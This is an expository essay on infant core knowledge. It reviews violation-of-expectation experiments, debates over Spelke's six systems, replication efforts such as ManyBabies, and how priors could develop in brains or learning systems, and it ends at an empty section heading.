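# Core knowledge in infants and how development could build it into a learning system

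## What core knowledge is and why its origin needs explaining

Core knowledge is a term from developmental psychology for a small set of mental systems that infants appear to have very early, perhaps from birth. These systems represent objects, places, number, the forms of things, agents who act, and social partners. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has done the most to develop the idea. Other psychologists dispute it, and even those who accept it still have to explain how a growing brain comes to have such systems before it has had much chance to learn anything. That question belongs as much to neuroscience and machine learning as to psychology.

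One of the founding experiments used a wooden screen and a yellow box. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, sat 21 infants, on average 5 months and 12 days old, on a parent's lap in front of a small stage. A screen on a hinge lay flat on the stage floor. It swung up and away from the infant through a half circle, like a drawbridge, and then swung back. The infants watched this until they lost interest. Then the experimenters stood the box behind the screen, in its path, and showed two events in turn. In one, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it after 120 degrees and came back. In the other, the screen rose, hid the box and kept going through the full 180 degrees, as if nothing stood there. (A one-way mirror and a second, identical stage made the trick possible.)

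The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though its full swing was the movement that had just bored them. If they had cared only about how the screen moved, they should have looked longer at the shorter swing. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that the infants thought the hidden box was still there and expected a solid screen to stop when it reached a solid box.

By five months an infant has been awake for well over a thousand hours, so these infants already had plenty of experience to learn from. But infants of that age do not yet pull a cloth off a hidden toy, and few can ever have seen a screen swing into a box, so the origin of their expectation needs explaining.

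### The claim and its rivals

Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, proposes that children learn so fast because they start with at least six systems, each dedicated to one kind of thing. She places these systems between perception and belief. Like perception, they run automatically and unconsciously, and on her account they already work at birth. Like beliefs, they represent abstract properties that the senses don't register directly, such as the solidity of an object nobody has touched. She also thinks they are ancient, because monkeys, birds and fish show similar abilities, and that people keep using them throughout life. Susan Carey, who also played a main part in developing the theory, counts three systems (objects, agents and number) and attributes much of later development to learning, as the philosopher Mark Cain explains in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*.

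When the screen experiment appeared, the leading account was that of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. He had observed that infants under about nine months don't look for a toy hidden under a cloth, even though they can grasp and lift. He concluded that for them a hidden object stops existing; it is "a mere image which reenters the void as soon as it vanishes." In his view, children build the idea of a lasting object later, through their own actions. Baillargeon and colleagues answered that searching requires an infant to combine two actions, one on the cloth and one on the toy, and that infants learn to do this at about nine months. They therefore wanted a test that required only looking.

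An older and broader rival is classical empiricism, the view of John Locke and David Hume that perception and general-purpose learning produce everything people know. Its defenders argue that a theory with one source of knowledge is simpler than a theory with two. Cain gives the usual replies that learning takes time, which is dangerous when survival depends on the lesson, and that some expectations appear before an infant could plausibly have had the experience to learn them. A newer position, rational constructivism, falls somewhere in between. Alison Gopnik, Fei Xu and others hold that children begin with innate theories but revise them by weighing evidence, much as scientists do, and soon overwrite them. Spelke's systems, by contrast, persist, and adults who learned physics at school still track objects with the system they had as babies.

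### What a longer look can and cannot mean

Much of this argument rests on stopwatches. Young infants can't answer questions, but they do decide what to look at and when to stop.

In the habituation method, a researcher shows an infant the same thing repeatedly until looking time falls to a set level. In the screen experiment, looking time over three trials in a row had to fall by at least half from its level in the first three trials, which took infants about seven trials. The researcher then shows something new alongside the old. If the infant looks longer at the new thing, this shows only that the infant can tell the two apart.

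Violation of expectation grew out of habituation but relies on a different inference. The researcher shows infants one event that fits an expectation and one that breaks it, and takes longer looking at the second as a sign that they held the expectation. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, point out that infants therefore don't need to be habituated first. In one study they describe, 4.5-month-olds saw the test events without habituation. They looked longer when a gloved hand released a box in midair and the box stayed there than when the hand released it on a platform. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box.

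In another study, a toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a window in its upper half. The rabbit was tall enough to show in the window but didn't. Infants of 5.5 months looked longer at this event than at a short rabbit making the same trip, unless they had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen. Those infants looked equally at both events, presumably because a second rabbit explains why none appeared in the window. The test displays were the same for both groups, so a preference for odd-looking displays can't account for the difference.

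But infants also have tastes, and the tastes can mimic surprise. Sometimes they prefer what is new. Sometimes, especially when they have not finished taking something in, they prefer what is familiar. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, wrote the problem down as simple arithmetic. Let L be an infant's general level of looking, CS the effect of a change in the screen's movement since habituation, CB the effect of a change in whether a block is present, and P the effect of impossibility. For infants who have grown used to the full swing with no block:

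Impossible event (full swing, block present): L − CS + CB + P

Possible event (short swing, block present): L + CS + CB − P

The difference is 2P − 2CS. It is positive if infants are surprised by the impossible event (P above zero), but also if they have no idea what is impossible and simply prefer the familiar swing (CS below zero). The 1985 design could not separate these explanations. Habituating other infants to the short swing can, because the difference then becomes 2P + 2CS. Bogartz and colleagues did this with 36 infants and concluded that novelty and familiarity alone explained the looking. In a second experiment, infants who had seen fewer warm-up trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as would be expected if they had not finished taking it in.

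That is a serious challenge, though the 1985 study contains a partial answer. Baillargeon and colleagues had also run 22 infants with the box off to one side, out of the screen's way. Those infants had grown bored with the same full swing, so a liking for it should have appeared there too, and overall it did not. (Infants who saw the full swing first did look longer at it, but only on the first pair of trials.)

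Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants between three and twelve months old. On average, infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at a new but unsurprising event than at the last habituation event, and 2.1 seconds longer at a surprising event than at the new but unsurprising one. If both increases had the same cause, the same conditions should enlarge both, but they did not. Studies that used full habituation found a bigger novelty effect but not a bigger surprise effect, and the surprise effect shrank with age while the novelty effect held steady. So infants' longer looking at surprising events does not seem to be just a response to novelty. The surprise effect is small, though, at about 0.29 of a standard deviation, and one of two tests for publication bias suggested that studies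 with weak results were missing.

Researchers disagree about whether to trust the violation-of-expectation method. Paulus (2022) argues that it relies on too many questionable assumptions and that infant psychology should abandon it, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool. Studies using other measures have had mixed results. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, found that six-month-olds looked longer both at a new object and at an object that someone had secretly swapped. Looking time therefore could not distinguish novelty from a broken expectation, but how much the infants looked to other people could. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues, in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, measured the pupils of 21 infants across several such tasks and found no consistent sign of surprise. The pooled data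 make Paulus's verdict look too harsh for the method as a whole, but a single small looking-time study is weak evidence.

Margoni and colleagues acknowledge that finding an expectation in an infant usually reveals little about how the infant acquired it. Better statistics won't remove this limit. A five-month-old who expects solid things to stop each other might have been born with that expectation or might have learned it in the crib.

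### Learning systems and priors

Some terms from machine learning, most of which also apply to brains, help in comparing those possibilities. A learning system is a brain or an artificial neural network whose connections change with the data it receives. Each connection in an artificial network has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. The closest equivalent in a brain is the strength of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. The weights determine what the network does with any input. Training data are the examples the network learns from. The learning objective is a score, such as how accurately the network predicts the next frame of a video, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to improve it.

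In self-supervised learning, a network learns to predict a hidden part of its input from the rest. The right answers come from the data itself, so no person has to label anything. Similarly, a baby who watches a ball roll behind a sofa can find out whether its guess was right when the ball comes out a second later.

A prior is whatever a learner brings to its data that makes some conclusions easier to reach than others. Bayes' rule shows where it enters. For two hypotheses A and B,

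P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last term is the prior. Suppose A is that the ball continues to exist behind the sofa, and B is that it vanishes and an identical ball appears at the other end at the right moment. Both predict the same view, so the middle term equals one and more watching will not change the odds. If the baby settles on A, something other than the view favoured A. That something need not be specific to objects, since a general preference for simple explanations would also favour A. Much of the dispute between Spelke and the empiricists is about whether such general preferences are enough.

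A prior in a neural network can lie in the layout of the connections, their starting weights, the learning rule, or the order in which the data arrive, so it does not have to be a list of probabilities. For example, many image-recognition networks reuse one set of weights across the whole picture, which builds in the assumption that an edge looks the same wherever it appears.

Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) compares a child, who becomes fluent after tens of millions of words, with a language model, which trains on tens of trillions, and attributes the millionfold gap to the prior knowledge each brings. Some of the gap must have other causes, since children also get sights, touch and people who answer back, which a word count leaves out.

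The location of priors in the brain also matters. Experience after birth shapes much of the fine wiring of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. The subcortical structures beneath it are older in evolutionary terms. One of them, the superior colliculus, receives signals directly from the eyes and helps turn the gaze toward things that move or stand out. Spelke thinks that newborn babies and newly hatched chicks process the motion of objects subcortically, which would put at least part of core knowledge outside the region that learns most.

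### Three ways to get a prior

Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, two computational cognitive scientists, propose that infants reason about objects with something like a video game's physics engine, a program that takes the positions and motions of solid bodies and calculates where they will be a moment later. This is a good description of what an infant might have, but programmers write a game's engine by hand, so the infant's must arise some other way. Spelke notes that, to her knowledge, Ullman and Tenenbaum have not discussed how the first such model might grow in an inexperienced mind.

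A prior can also be learned from the world, with earlier learning shaping later expectations. This clearly happens, but it can't fully explain any ability that is present before the relevant experience, and it doesn't explain how the learning started.

An inherited developmental process can also produce the prior. The genome only has to contain instructions for growing a brain that, during development, comes to treat objects as solid, not a statement that objects are solid. Some of that growth may involve learning, which is one reason the word "innate" is so confusing.

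Theories of core knowledge mostly don't explain where the first representations come from. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that Carey and Spelke begin with innate representations and explain how they develop, but not how a lineage of animals first came to have any. The same question arises in individual development, where a fertilised egg that represents nothing becomes a newborn that, if Spelke is right, represents quite a lot.

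A proposal for this third route has to be biologically plausible, because it is easy to propose a process that no animal could carry out. To be plausible, it has to meet four conditions.

Its learning rules should be local, because a synapse has access to the activity of the two cells it joins and perhaps to a chemical signal broadcast across a region. The classic local rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection in proportion to the product of the two cells' activity: Δw = η × x × y, where w is the weight, x and y are the activities and η sets the speed of learning. Backpropagation, the method that trains most artificial networks, instead calculates how much each weight contributed to the final error and adjusts it accordingly. Whether brains have any close equivalent is an open question.

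The human genome is also too small to list the strength of every connection in the brain. It has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, while an adult brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. Whatever the genome specifies therefore has to be compact.

The process must also work with only the data a fetus or infant has. Before birth, that means muffled sound, touch, the fetus's own movements and spontaneous neural activity. After birth, it also includes a few months of blurry sight. A network that needs millions of labelled photographs does not explain a newborn's abilities, though it may still be a useful model of the adult visual system.

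Finally, the process has to work despite variation. Babies differ in their genes, are born weeks early or late, and grow up in very different homes, yet most end up with much the same grasp of objects and places. Biologists call this tendency canalisation. Spelke describes a young blind child who was led from her mother to each of three objects in a room, and who then walked more or less directly from one object to another along a path she had never taken. The process could not have given her this ability if it needed every input to arrive on schedule.

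Four candidate routes meet at least some of these conditions, and a brain could use all of them. A nervous system that is active before it receives sensory input could train on that activity. Simple inborn circuits, many of them subcortical, could direct an infant's attention to the right things and supply teaching signals that guide what the cortex learns from them. Inherited constraints on wiring, learning rules and the timing of growth could make almost any normal experience lead to the same result. Evolution could favour animals that learn the essentials faster, until their descendants need hardly any experience to acquire them.

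## What the six core systems are said to contain

To build core knowledge as Spelke describes it, growth or learning would have to produce systems that each pick out one kind of thing, keep track of a few abstract properties and ignore much that any adult would notice. The same omissions turn up at different ages and in different species. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, call these omissions signature limits and use them to recognise a system wherever it appears.

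### Objects

Kinzler and Spelke describe three principles of the object system. Objects move as connected, bounded wholes (cohesion). They move along unbroken, unobstructed paths (continuity). They change each other's motion only when they touch (contact). The infants in the screen experiment needed the continuity principle, because a box obstructed the screen's path. Infants can follow about three objects at a time.

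*Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (Kellman and Spelke, 1983) examined whether infants see a partly hidden object as a single object. The experimenters tested 32 infants with an average age of 3 months and 29 days. Half of them watched a black rod, about half a metre long and slightly tilted, slide from side to side behind a tan block that hid its middle. The other half watched a version in which the top of the rod moved while the bottom stayed still, which adults don't see as a single rod. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the block and alternately showed them a whole rod and two short rods with a 10-centimetre gap between them.

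Infants who had seen both ends move together showed no new interest in the whole rod and looked much longer at the broken one. The comparison group looked about equally at both. (For some of the infants the "rod" behind the block really was two pieces, so they inferred a connection that wasn't there.)

In later experiments the rod stood still, and the infants showed no expectation about whether it was one object, even though its two ends had the same colour and lined up exactly. This was evidence against the Gestalt view that the mind naturally completes the simplest figure. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987), in *Object and Observer Motion in the Perception of Objects by Infants*, then moved 16-week-olds past the display. The infants could tell their own motion from the rod's, and only the rod's motion led them to see one object.

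Xu and Carey (1996) reported the system's best-known limit in *Infants' metaphysics*. They first showed 24 ten-month-olds a stage with two screens and a gap between them. For half the infants, a toy came out from behind the left screen and went back, then an identical toy did the same from behind the right screen. Nothing crossed the gap, so there had to be two toys. When the experimenter removed the screens, these infants looked longer at one toy (9.3 seconds) than at two (7.5 seconds), although without the preceding events they had looked slightly longer at two.

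Then Xu and Carey used a single wide screen and two different toys, such as a duck and a foam ball. The duck came out on one side and went back, and the ball came out on the other. An adult would conclude that there were two objects, but the ten-month-olds looked about as long at one toy as at two. They had noticed the difference, because they watched the event longer when the toys differed than when they were identical, but they didn't use it to count objects.

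Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, question this reading because the infants had to compare two separate events, the toys' comings and goings and then the bare stage. An infant might fail at that comparison and still know that a duck isn't a ball. But *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation* reports a similar failure without a screen. Ten-month-olds who saw a cup sitting on a shoe did not treat them as two objects unless they had seen one move separately from the other. Twelve-month-olds did so without this cue. This makes it more likely that the younger infants have a real limit, though a short-lived one. Infants can overcome it even earlier when the toys are named. According to Spelke, infants from about nine months infer two objects behind the screen if someone says "Look, a truck" and "Look, a duck" as the toys appear,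 but not if they say "a toy" both times.

### Places

The place system represents distance and direction, particularly those of the surfaces that border the ground. It seems to represent almost nothing else about a room.

Ken Cheng, a psychologist who studies animal navigation, showed rats where food was in a rectangular room and then disoriented them. The rats searched by the shape of the room, though it had plenty of other clues, including one white wall among black ones and a smell near the food. Shape alone is a poor guide in a rectangle, because a corner with a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right has the same shape as the corner diagonally opposite. The rats didn't use the white wall to tell the two corners apart.

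Spelke and Linda Hermer adapted the test for 18-month-old toddlers, expecting humans to do better. They hid a toy in a corner of a rectangular room, slowly turned the child with eyes closed until the child lost track, and then let the child search. The toddlers behaved like the rats, ignoring brightly coloured walls and attractive toys. They did use such landmarks when they had not been disoriented, so they had seen and remembered the landmarks.

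Sang Ah Lee, working with Spelke, later tested whether children respond to a room's real shape or its apparent one. She covered the walls with dots of different sizes, which made some walls look farther away than others. Children could find their bearings in a square room that looked slightly rectangular, but not in a slightly rectangular room that looked square. Adults do use a coloured wall, and say so when asked how they chose a corner. In a room without landmarks, many say they guessed, although they searched only in the corners that fit the room's shape.

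Children could learn a lot about rooms in their first eighteen months. Young infants can't move around by themselves, so the case that this system exists at the start of life depends on evidence from other animals.

### Number

Newborns have some sense of number. Izard and colleagues (2009), whose experiment Spelke describes, played newborns sequences of syllables while showing them pictures of several objects. The infants looked longer when the number of objects matched the number of syllables if the numbers being compared were 4 and 12, but not if they were 4 and 8. Xu and Spelke (2000) reported in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants* that infants can distinguish numbers in a 2:1 ratio at six months.

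A simple model shows why the ratio is what counts. Kinzler and Spelke note that the imprecision of these representations grows in proportion to the number. Suppose an infant's impression of n things varies around n with a standard deviation of w × n, where w measures how blurry the infant's sense of number is. The ease of telling a from b is then

d = |a − b| / (w × √(a² + b²))

For 4 against 12 this comes to 0.63/w. It is 0.45/w for both 4 against 8 and 8 against 16, even though the difference doubles from 4 to 8. Newborns succeed at the 1:3 ratio and fail at 1:2. By six months w has shrunk enough for them to succeed at both.

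The system also supports rough arithmetic. If ten objects go behind a screen and five come out, infants look longer when the screen lifts to reveal ten than when it reveals five. But the system can't represent exactly seven, or the difference between seven and eight.

Infants process small sets differently from large ones. *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants* describes an experiment by Starkey and Cooper in which infants told two dots from three but not four from six. Both pairs have the same ratio, so a ratio-based system should have treated them alike. In Spelke's view, the object system handles sets of up to about three by tracking each item. She also holds that it interferes with the number system, so that a person can attend to the individual items or to the set as a whole, but not to both at once.

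Sceptics have long worried that infants respond to something that varies with number, such as total duration or total area, rather than to number itself. Spelke's best answer is a study in which Gennari and colleagues (2023) played sequences of 4 or 12 tones to three-month-olds, many of them asleep. They recorded electrical activity with 256 scalp sensors and trained a program to identify the number from the recordings, using examples chosen so that it could succeed only by ignoring duration. The program succeeded, and with no further training it also worked on recordings made while the infants were awake and looking at pictures of 4 or 12 things. It even distinguished the third tone in a sequence from the seventh, though not the third from the fifth. Spelke therefore leaves open whether the core system itself is approximate or whether perception and memory blur an exact one.

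### Forms

The system for forms is the least studied of the six. Spelke proposes that it represents the shapes and uses of kinds of things, perhaps especially living things that don't move about, such as trees. An animal can tell from a tree's shape whether it offers food or shelter. Spelke leaves the evidence out of her précis for lack of space. The duck and ball experiment gives one reason to suspect that such a system exists, since the infants registered the toys' shapes even though they didn't use shape to count objects. It is unclear whether that takes a dedicated system or just ordinary vision.

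### Agents and social beings

An agent is anything that moves itself to get something. Infants expect agents, like objects, not to pass through walls. They also expect agents to have goals, to see what they are doing, to cause changes by acting and not to waste effort.

Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) tested the last expectation on three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things. The infants watched a person reach up and over a barrier to touch an object, which lit up on contact. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the barrier. The infants then looked longer when the hand took the same curved path as before than when it went straight to the object, even though the curved path was familiar. They showed no such difference when the researchers edited the videos so that the object changed without the hand touching it. So three-month-olds seem to expect a person to act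 efficiently only when they can see that the action has an effect.

By ten months, infants can also infer how much a character wants something from how hard it works to get it. If a character works harder to reach one target than another, infants expect it to choose that target when both are equally easy to reach.

This knowledge has wide gaps, though. Newborns watch the movements of a hen as attentively as those of a person. Three-month-olds don't expect a reaching hand to be aiming for an object rather than a place, though they quickly learn either goal from examples. Infants under about ten months don't expect two people in conversation to keep facing each other after swapping sides.

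Spelke gives that last job to a separate system for social beings, who share attention and feelings and form lasting bonds. In an experiment by Ashley Thomas and colleagues, 12-month-olds saw a video of their own parent imitating one of two puppets. Then the parent left, both puppets moved their mouths, and a voice called the baby by name. The babies looked to the puppet their parent had imitated. When the adult in the video was a stranger, they showed no such preference. They seem to have concluded that their parent's friend was the one who would know their name.

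This system has limits too. Newborns attend equally to the gaze of a person, a monkey and a sheep. Nine-month-olds smile at people who copy their gestures, but not at people who copy what they do with objects. Spelke suspects that young infants can see a person as an agent or as a social partner, but not as both at once, which would explain why they don't yet understand pointing or gifts. There is less evidence for this system than for the object and number systems. The main experiments she cites come from her collaborators, and she knows of no detailed model of the system.

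### Whether the six belong together

According to Spelke, the systems are alike in more than their bareness. Besides being ancient, early, abstract, automatic, unconscious and lifelong, they compete for attention. She argues that these features come as a package:

- A system inherited from a very distant ancestor must have worked in every environment that the ancestor's descendants moved into. It is therefore more likely to contain something like "plant" than "coconut".
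- Anything that general is also useful to people of every age and culture, so it should last a lifetime.
- To survive while newer parts of the brain evolved on top of it, the system had to run without their permission, and so without conscious control.
- It also has to serve whatever the animal is doing at the moment, so attention to the right kind of thing should switch it on. Two systems that need attention will then get in each other's way.

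Each step makes the next more likely without guaranteeing it. The step from "unaffected by newer brain systems" to "unconscious" looks the weakest, because people are aware of colours even though they cannot control seeing them.

Critics reply that the shared features don't mark off a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature. Their best example is categorical perception, the tendency to perceive a smooth range of stimuli as separate classes, as when a gradual change in sound suddenly turns a "b" into a "p". It is automatic and unconscious, and it serves many domains. Spelke answers that such processes help people perceive efficiently but don't supply knowledge about any particular kind of thing. The distinction is sensible, but it means that the systems' content sets core knowledge apart, and that the shared features do less to define it than she claims.

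Rongzhi Liu and Fei Xu found that preschool children, when asked questions, readily develop beliefs that go against core knowledge of agents, but less readily develop beliefs that go against core knowledge of objects or number. They conclude that the object and number systems resemble perception and that the agent and social systems resemble belief, which would divide the six systems into two kinds. Spelke says that the children's explicit beliefs changed but their core systems did not. She may be right, but her claim is hard to test if every sign of change counts as a change in belief. The vision scientist Brian Scholl would drop the category of core systems altogether and call them perceptual. Spelke doubts that perception could account for finding one's way to a place out of sight or remembering who is related to whom.

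The list has also changed over time. In 2007 Kinzler and Spelke counted four systems and saw hints of a fifth. By 2024 Spelke listed six, while Carey still lists three. The evidence for an object system with particular limits is much stronger than the evidence for six systems of the same type.

### A physics engine run forwards and backwards

Ullman and Tenenbaum give the object system a more exact form by comparing it to the physics engine in a video game. The engine stores a size, rough shape, mass, position and velocity for each body, and updates them many times a second using simplified Newtonian mechanics. A separate graphics engine turns the result into a picture. Spelke likes the comparison because it shows how core knowledge could differ both from vision, which would need something like the graphics engine, and from the equations people learn at school.

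Take a ball that rolls to the right at 20 centimetres a second and disappears behind a screen 40 centimetres wide. (The numbers are invented.) At each step the engine adds speed times elapsed time to the ball's position:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + v × Δt

The screen doesn't affect this calculation, because it blocks light but not the ball. After one second the ball is behind the middle of the screen, and after two seconds it should come out on the right. The engine needs no extra rule that hidden objects persist.

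Now suppose that three seconds pass and no ball appears. The engine can also help to work out why. There might be nothing behind the screen (call this E), or there might be a box that nobody has seen (call this B). Boxes are rarely there, so let P(E) be 0.9 and P(B) be 0.1. Run forward with no box, the engine gives a ball that is still missing after three seconds in, say, 2 per cent of runs, when something slows it down. With a box, the ball is missing in 95 per cent. By Bayes' rule,

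P(B | no ball) = (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) = 0.095 / 0.113 ≈ 0.84

The most likely explanation is now an unseen solid object. Psychologists call this reasoning "inverting the model", because it works back from what happened to what would have caused it.

A third possibility, that the ball went out of existence, has a prior probability of zero because the engine has no step that deletes a ball. If someone now lifts the screen to show an empty stage, with neither ball nor box, the engine cannot account for it, so one would expect the infant to look for a long time.

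A game engine keeps each body's shape, so it would detect the change if a duck went behind a screen and a ball came out. Ten-month-olds apparently aren't surprised by this, so the infant system must record where things are and leave out most of what they are. The looking experiments also don't show that infants simulate anything, because any mechanism that produced the same expectations would produce the same looks.

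The model specifies fairly clearly what development would have to build. A growing brain would need an internal state that persists when the input stops, a rule for moving that state forward in time, a way to divide a scene into bodies by how they move, and a link from failed predictions to attention. It would not need to know about particular kinds of object, such as ducks or shoes. The other systems would need their own versions. Spelke suggests that the place system simulates routes and that the agent system simulates efficient action.

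### Arguments over the contents

Several of the people who accept that infants start out with core systems still disagree about what is in them.

Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, thinks that core representations are probably image-like. In an image-like, or iconic, representation, the parts stand for parts of the thing, as they do on a map. An iconic representation of three contains the representation of two, just as a longer line contains a shorter one, whereas the word "three" doesn't contain the word "two". Her evidence includes infants who watch crackers go into two buckets and then crawl to the one with more cracker in it. They can do this only for small sets, yet they compare total amounts, which suggests to her that they hold a picture-like record of each cracker, including its size. She calls the claim that all core knowledge has this format a guess. It leads her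 to think that language needs a further innate system of a different kind, because words and sentences aren't pictures.

Spelke rejects the choice between language-like and picture-like representations. A physics or graphics engine is a language-like program that produces a picture-like simulated scene. The place system also seems to combine the two, because a planned route is both a string of separate places and a single imagined journey. If she is right, a developmental process would have to produce both something with combinable parts and something that resembles the world.

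The philosophers Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, argue for more innate structure. They think the main question is what belongs to the acquisition base, which is everything unlearned from which a person acquires concepts. It could include much that doesn't look like a core system, such as biases of attention and memory, or isolated representations of exactly one, two and three. They also argue that a child with no innate sense of possibility could never learn the idea of what might have been, because the child couldn't form the hypothesis.

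Spelke worries that a richer starting stock of concepts slows learning, because learners have more combinations of ideas to search through. Margolis and Laurence answer that adults have far more concepts than infants and still learn well enough. Spelke partly agrees with them about the concept of possibility, but thinks the place system may already supply it. When a rat finds its usual path blocked, it pauses, and the cells in its brain that mark locations fire in sequences that correspond to different routes before the rat picks one.

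The psychologists Susan Hespos and Lance Rips found that infants distinguish liquids and other non-solid substances from objects, which might point to another core system. Spelke thinks the infants could have learned the difference, and proposes testing newborns, or animals whose entire experience is known. She would also like to know whether infants expect water to rise when something sinks into it.

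The sharpest dispute is over morality. Hamlin (2023), in *Core morality?*, reviews evidence that young infants understand social goals such as helping, and interprets it as evidence of an early moral core. Spelke holds that infants cannot represent such goals until the agent and social systems start to combine, at about ten months. An infant who prefers a helpful puppet may simply find it more interesting because it ended a dull series of failures. Moral judgement also depends on intentions. Pushing someone up a hill is kind if the aim is to get them to the top but not if it is to get them out of the way, even though the two pushes look the same.

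### Helpers, hinderers and 1,018 infants

Much of this argument goes back to a 2007 experiment by Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. They showed infants of six and ten months a puppet show in which a "climber" tried and failed to get up a steep hill. One character pushed it up from below and another pushed it back down. When they then offered the infants both characters, most reached for the helper.

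*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) attributed the infants' choices to simple associations with eye-catching events, such as the climber bouncing when it reached the top. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) compared the bouncing with a social cue and concluded that the infants' choices depended on whether the climber looked toward its goal. But when Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the study in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, with detailed advice from Hamlin but using animated videos and slightly older infants, 16 of 32 infants chose the helper.

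The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that repeat infant studies together. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), including Hamlin, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents and could use the data of 567, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months. When the characters helped or hindered the climber, 49.34 per cent of the infants chose the helper. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, and 55.85 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from half, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

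If the two conditions were about the same size, the margin of error on the first figure is roughly six percentage points either way. That is consistent with a weak preference, but not with one near the 75 per cent that Hamlin and Wynn reported in 2011 for a similar show about opening a box. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, had already tried and failed twice to repeat that result. The loss of 451 infants from the ManyBabies sample is large and could matter if the fussy ones would have chosen differently, but nothing suggests they would have.

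The result counts against the idea that infants in their first year reliably prefer helpers, at least when they choose by reaching after the hill show. It doesn't test whether they expect hidden objects to persist or hands to take the most direct path. It also has little bearing on Spelke's account of core systems, since she never counted morality as one. But it does mean that she and Hamlin have been explaining a preference that the hill show may not produce.

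Other scenes and measures may detect a preference for helpers more reliably. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026), infants looked longer at a puppet that had helped with a ball, and the researchers suggest that looking is a less noisy measure than a single reach. Even a reliable preference could have more than one explanation. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) raises the possibility that infants take helping as a sign that two characters are close, not that one of them is good, which would fit Spelke's social system fairly well. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025), 12-month-olds watched a helper clear an obstacle from another character's path, but then did not seem to expect it to clear whichever obstacle required the most effort from that character.

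*What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), which looks back on ten years of ManyBabies, reports that some infant findings replicate well and others do not, and that larger samples alone won't fix the weaknesses of the methods. The rod experiment tested 32 infants and the two-screen experiment 24, but many later studies support their findings about objects, so a single failed replication would not overturn them. There is much less evidence for the social system.

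## What it means to call knowledge innate

Spelke argues that core knowledge is innate and her critics argue that it isn't, but they often mean different things by "innate". In everyday speech, an innate trait is one that a creature is born with, or that belongs to its nature. In *Innateness and the sciences*, Mameli and Bateson (2006) examined 26 candidates for a scientific definition that would match this everyday idea and found a problem with each.

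Some of the candidates fit nothing. If a trait is innate only when genes alone produce it, then no trait is innate, because genes do nothing without a cell and a supply of food. Others fit everything, since genes have some influence on every trait. Heritability sounds more promising because geneticists can measure it. In its broad sense it is

H² = V_G / V_P

where V_P is how much a trait varies in a population (its variance) and V_G is the part of that variance that comes from genetic differences. Suppose everyone in a population has two legs except for a few people who lost one in an accident. None of the variance is genetic, so the heritability of having two legs is zero, although few traits seem more inborn.

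Eight of the candidate meanings of "innate" pick out a property worth studying. For example, a trait may appear reliably at a particular stage of life, be typical of the species, or be an adaptation, meaning that it spread because natural selection favoured it. But a trait can have some of these properties without the others. Ospreys' skill at snatching live fish from the water is typical of the species and plausibly an adaptation, yet each bird needs long practice to acquire it. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* therefore calls it highly unreliable to infer that a trait is innate because it is an adaptation, and then that it develops without learning because it is innate.

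The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) describes studies in which philosophers gave people short accounts of birdsong and asked whether the song was innate. Being told either that the environment didn't affect the song or that the song was typical of the species was enough for people to call it innate. Being told that it was useful had a similar but weaker effect. Scientists answered much as everyone else did.

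Cain thinks research can go ahead without a settled definition of innateness, just as people can ask what they know without a theory of knowledge. That is fine as long as every reasonable definition gives the same answer, but reasonable definitions often disagree about whether an ability found in newborns is innate.

### Three hard cases

A newly hatched mallard duckling prefers the call of a mallard hen to the calls of other birds, even if it hatched in an incubator and has never heard a hen. The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb found that ducklings peep inside the egg and hear both themselves and their siblings. When he muted embryos and kept them apart from others, the ducklings no longer reliably chose the mallard hen's call over a chicken's. The peeps differ from the hen's call in many ways, so the ducklings can't simply have memorised her call from them. Mameli and Bateson conclude that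 the peeps neither teach the duckling the hen's call nor merely keep its development going, as warmth does.

Spontaneous activity in the visual system, such as retinal waves, arises before the eyes have seen anything and can shape the brain's circuits. If it prepares a circuit well enough, an animal could judge depth the first time it sees a surface. Spelke suggests that an innate ability to perceive depth might emerge or become sharper in this way.

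Finally, almost any upbringing would teach some things. Mameli and Bateson give the example of the belief that water is a liquid, which a child could fail to learn only by growing up somewhere with no liquid water. The expectation that hidden objects still exist might be like this, because every home provides examples from the first day.

### Present at birth, unlearned, or beyond psychology

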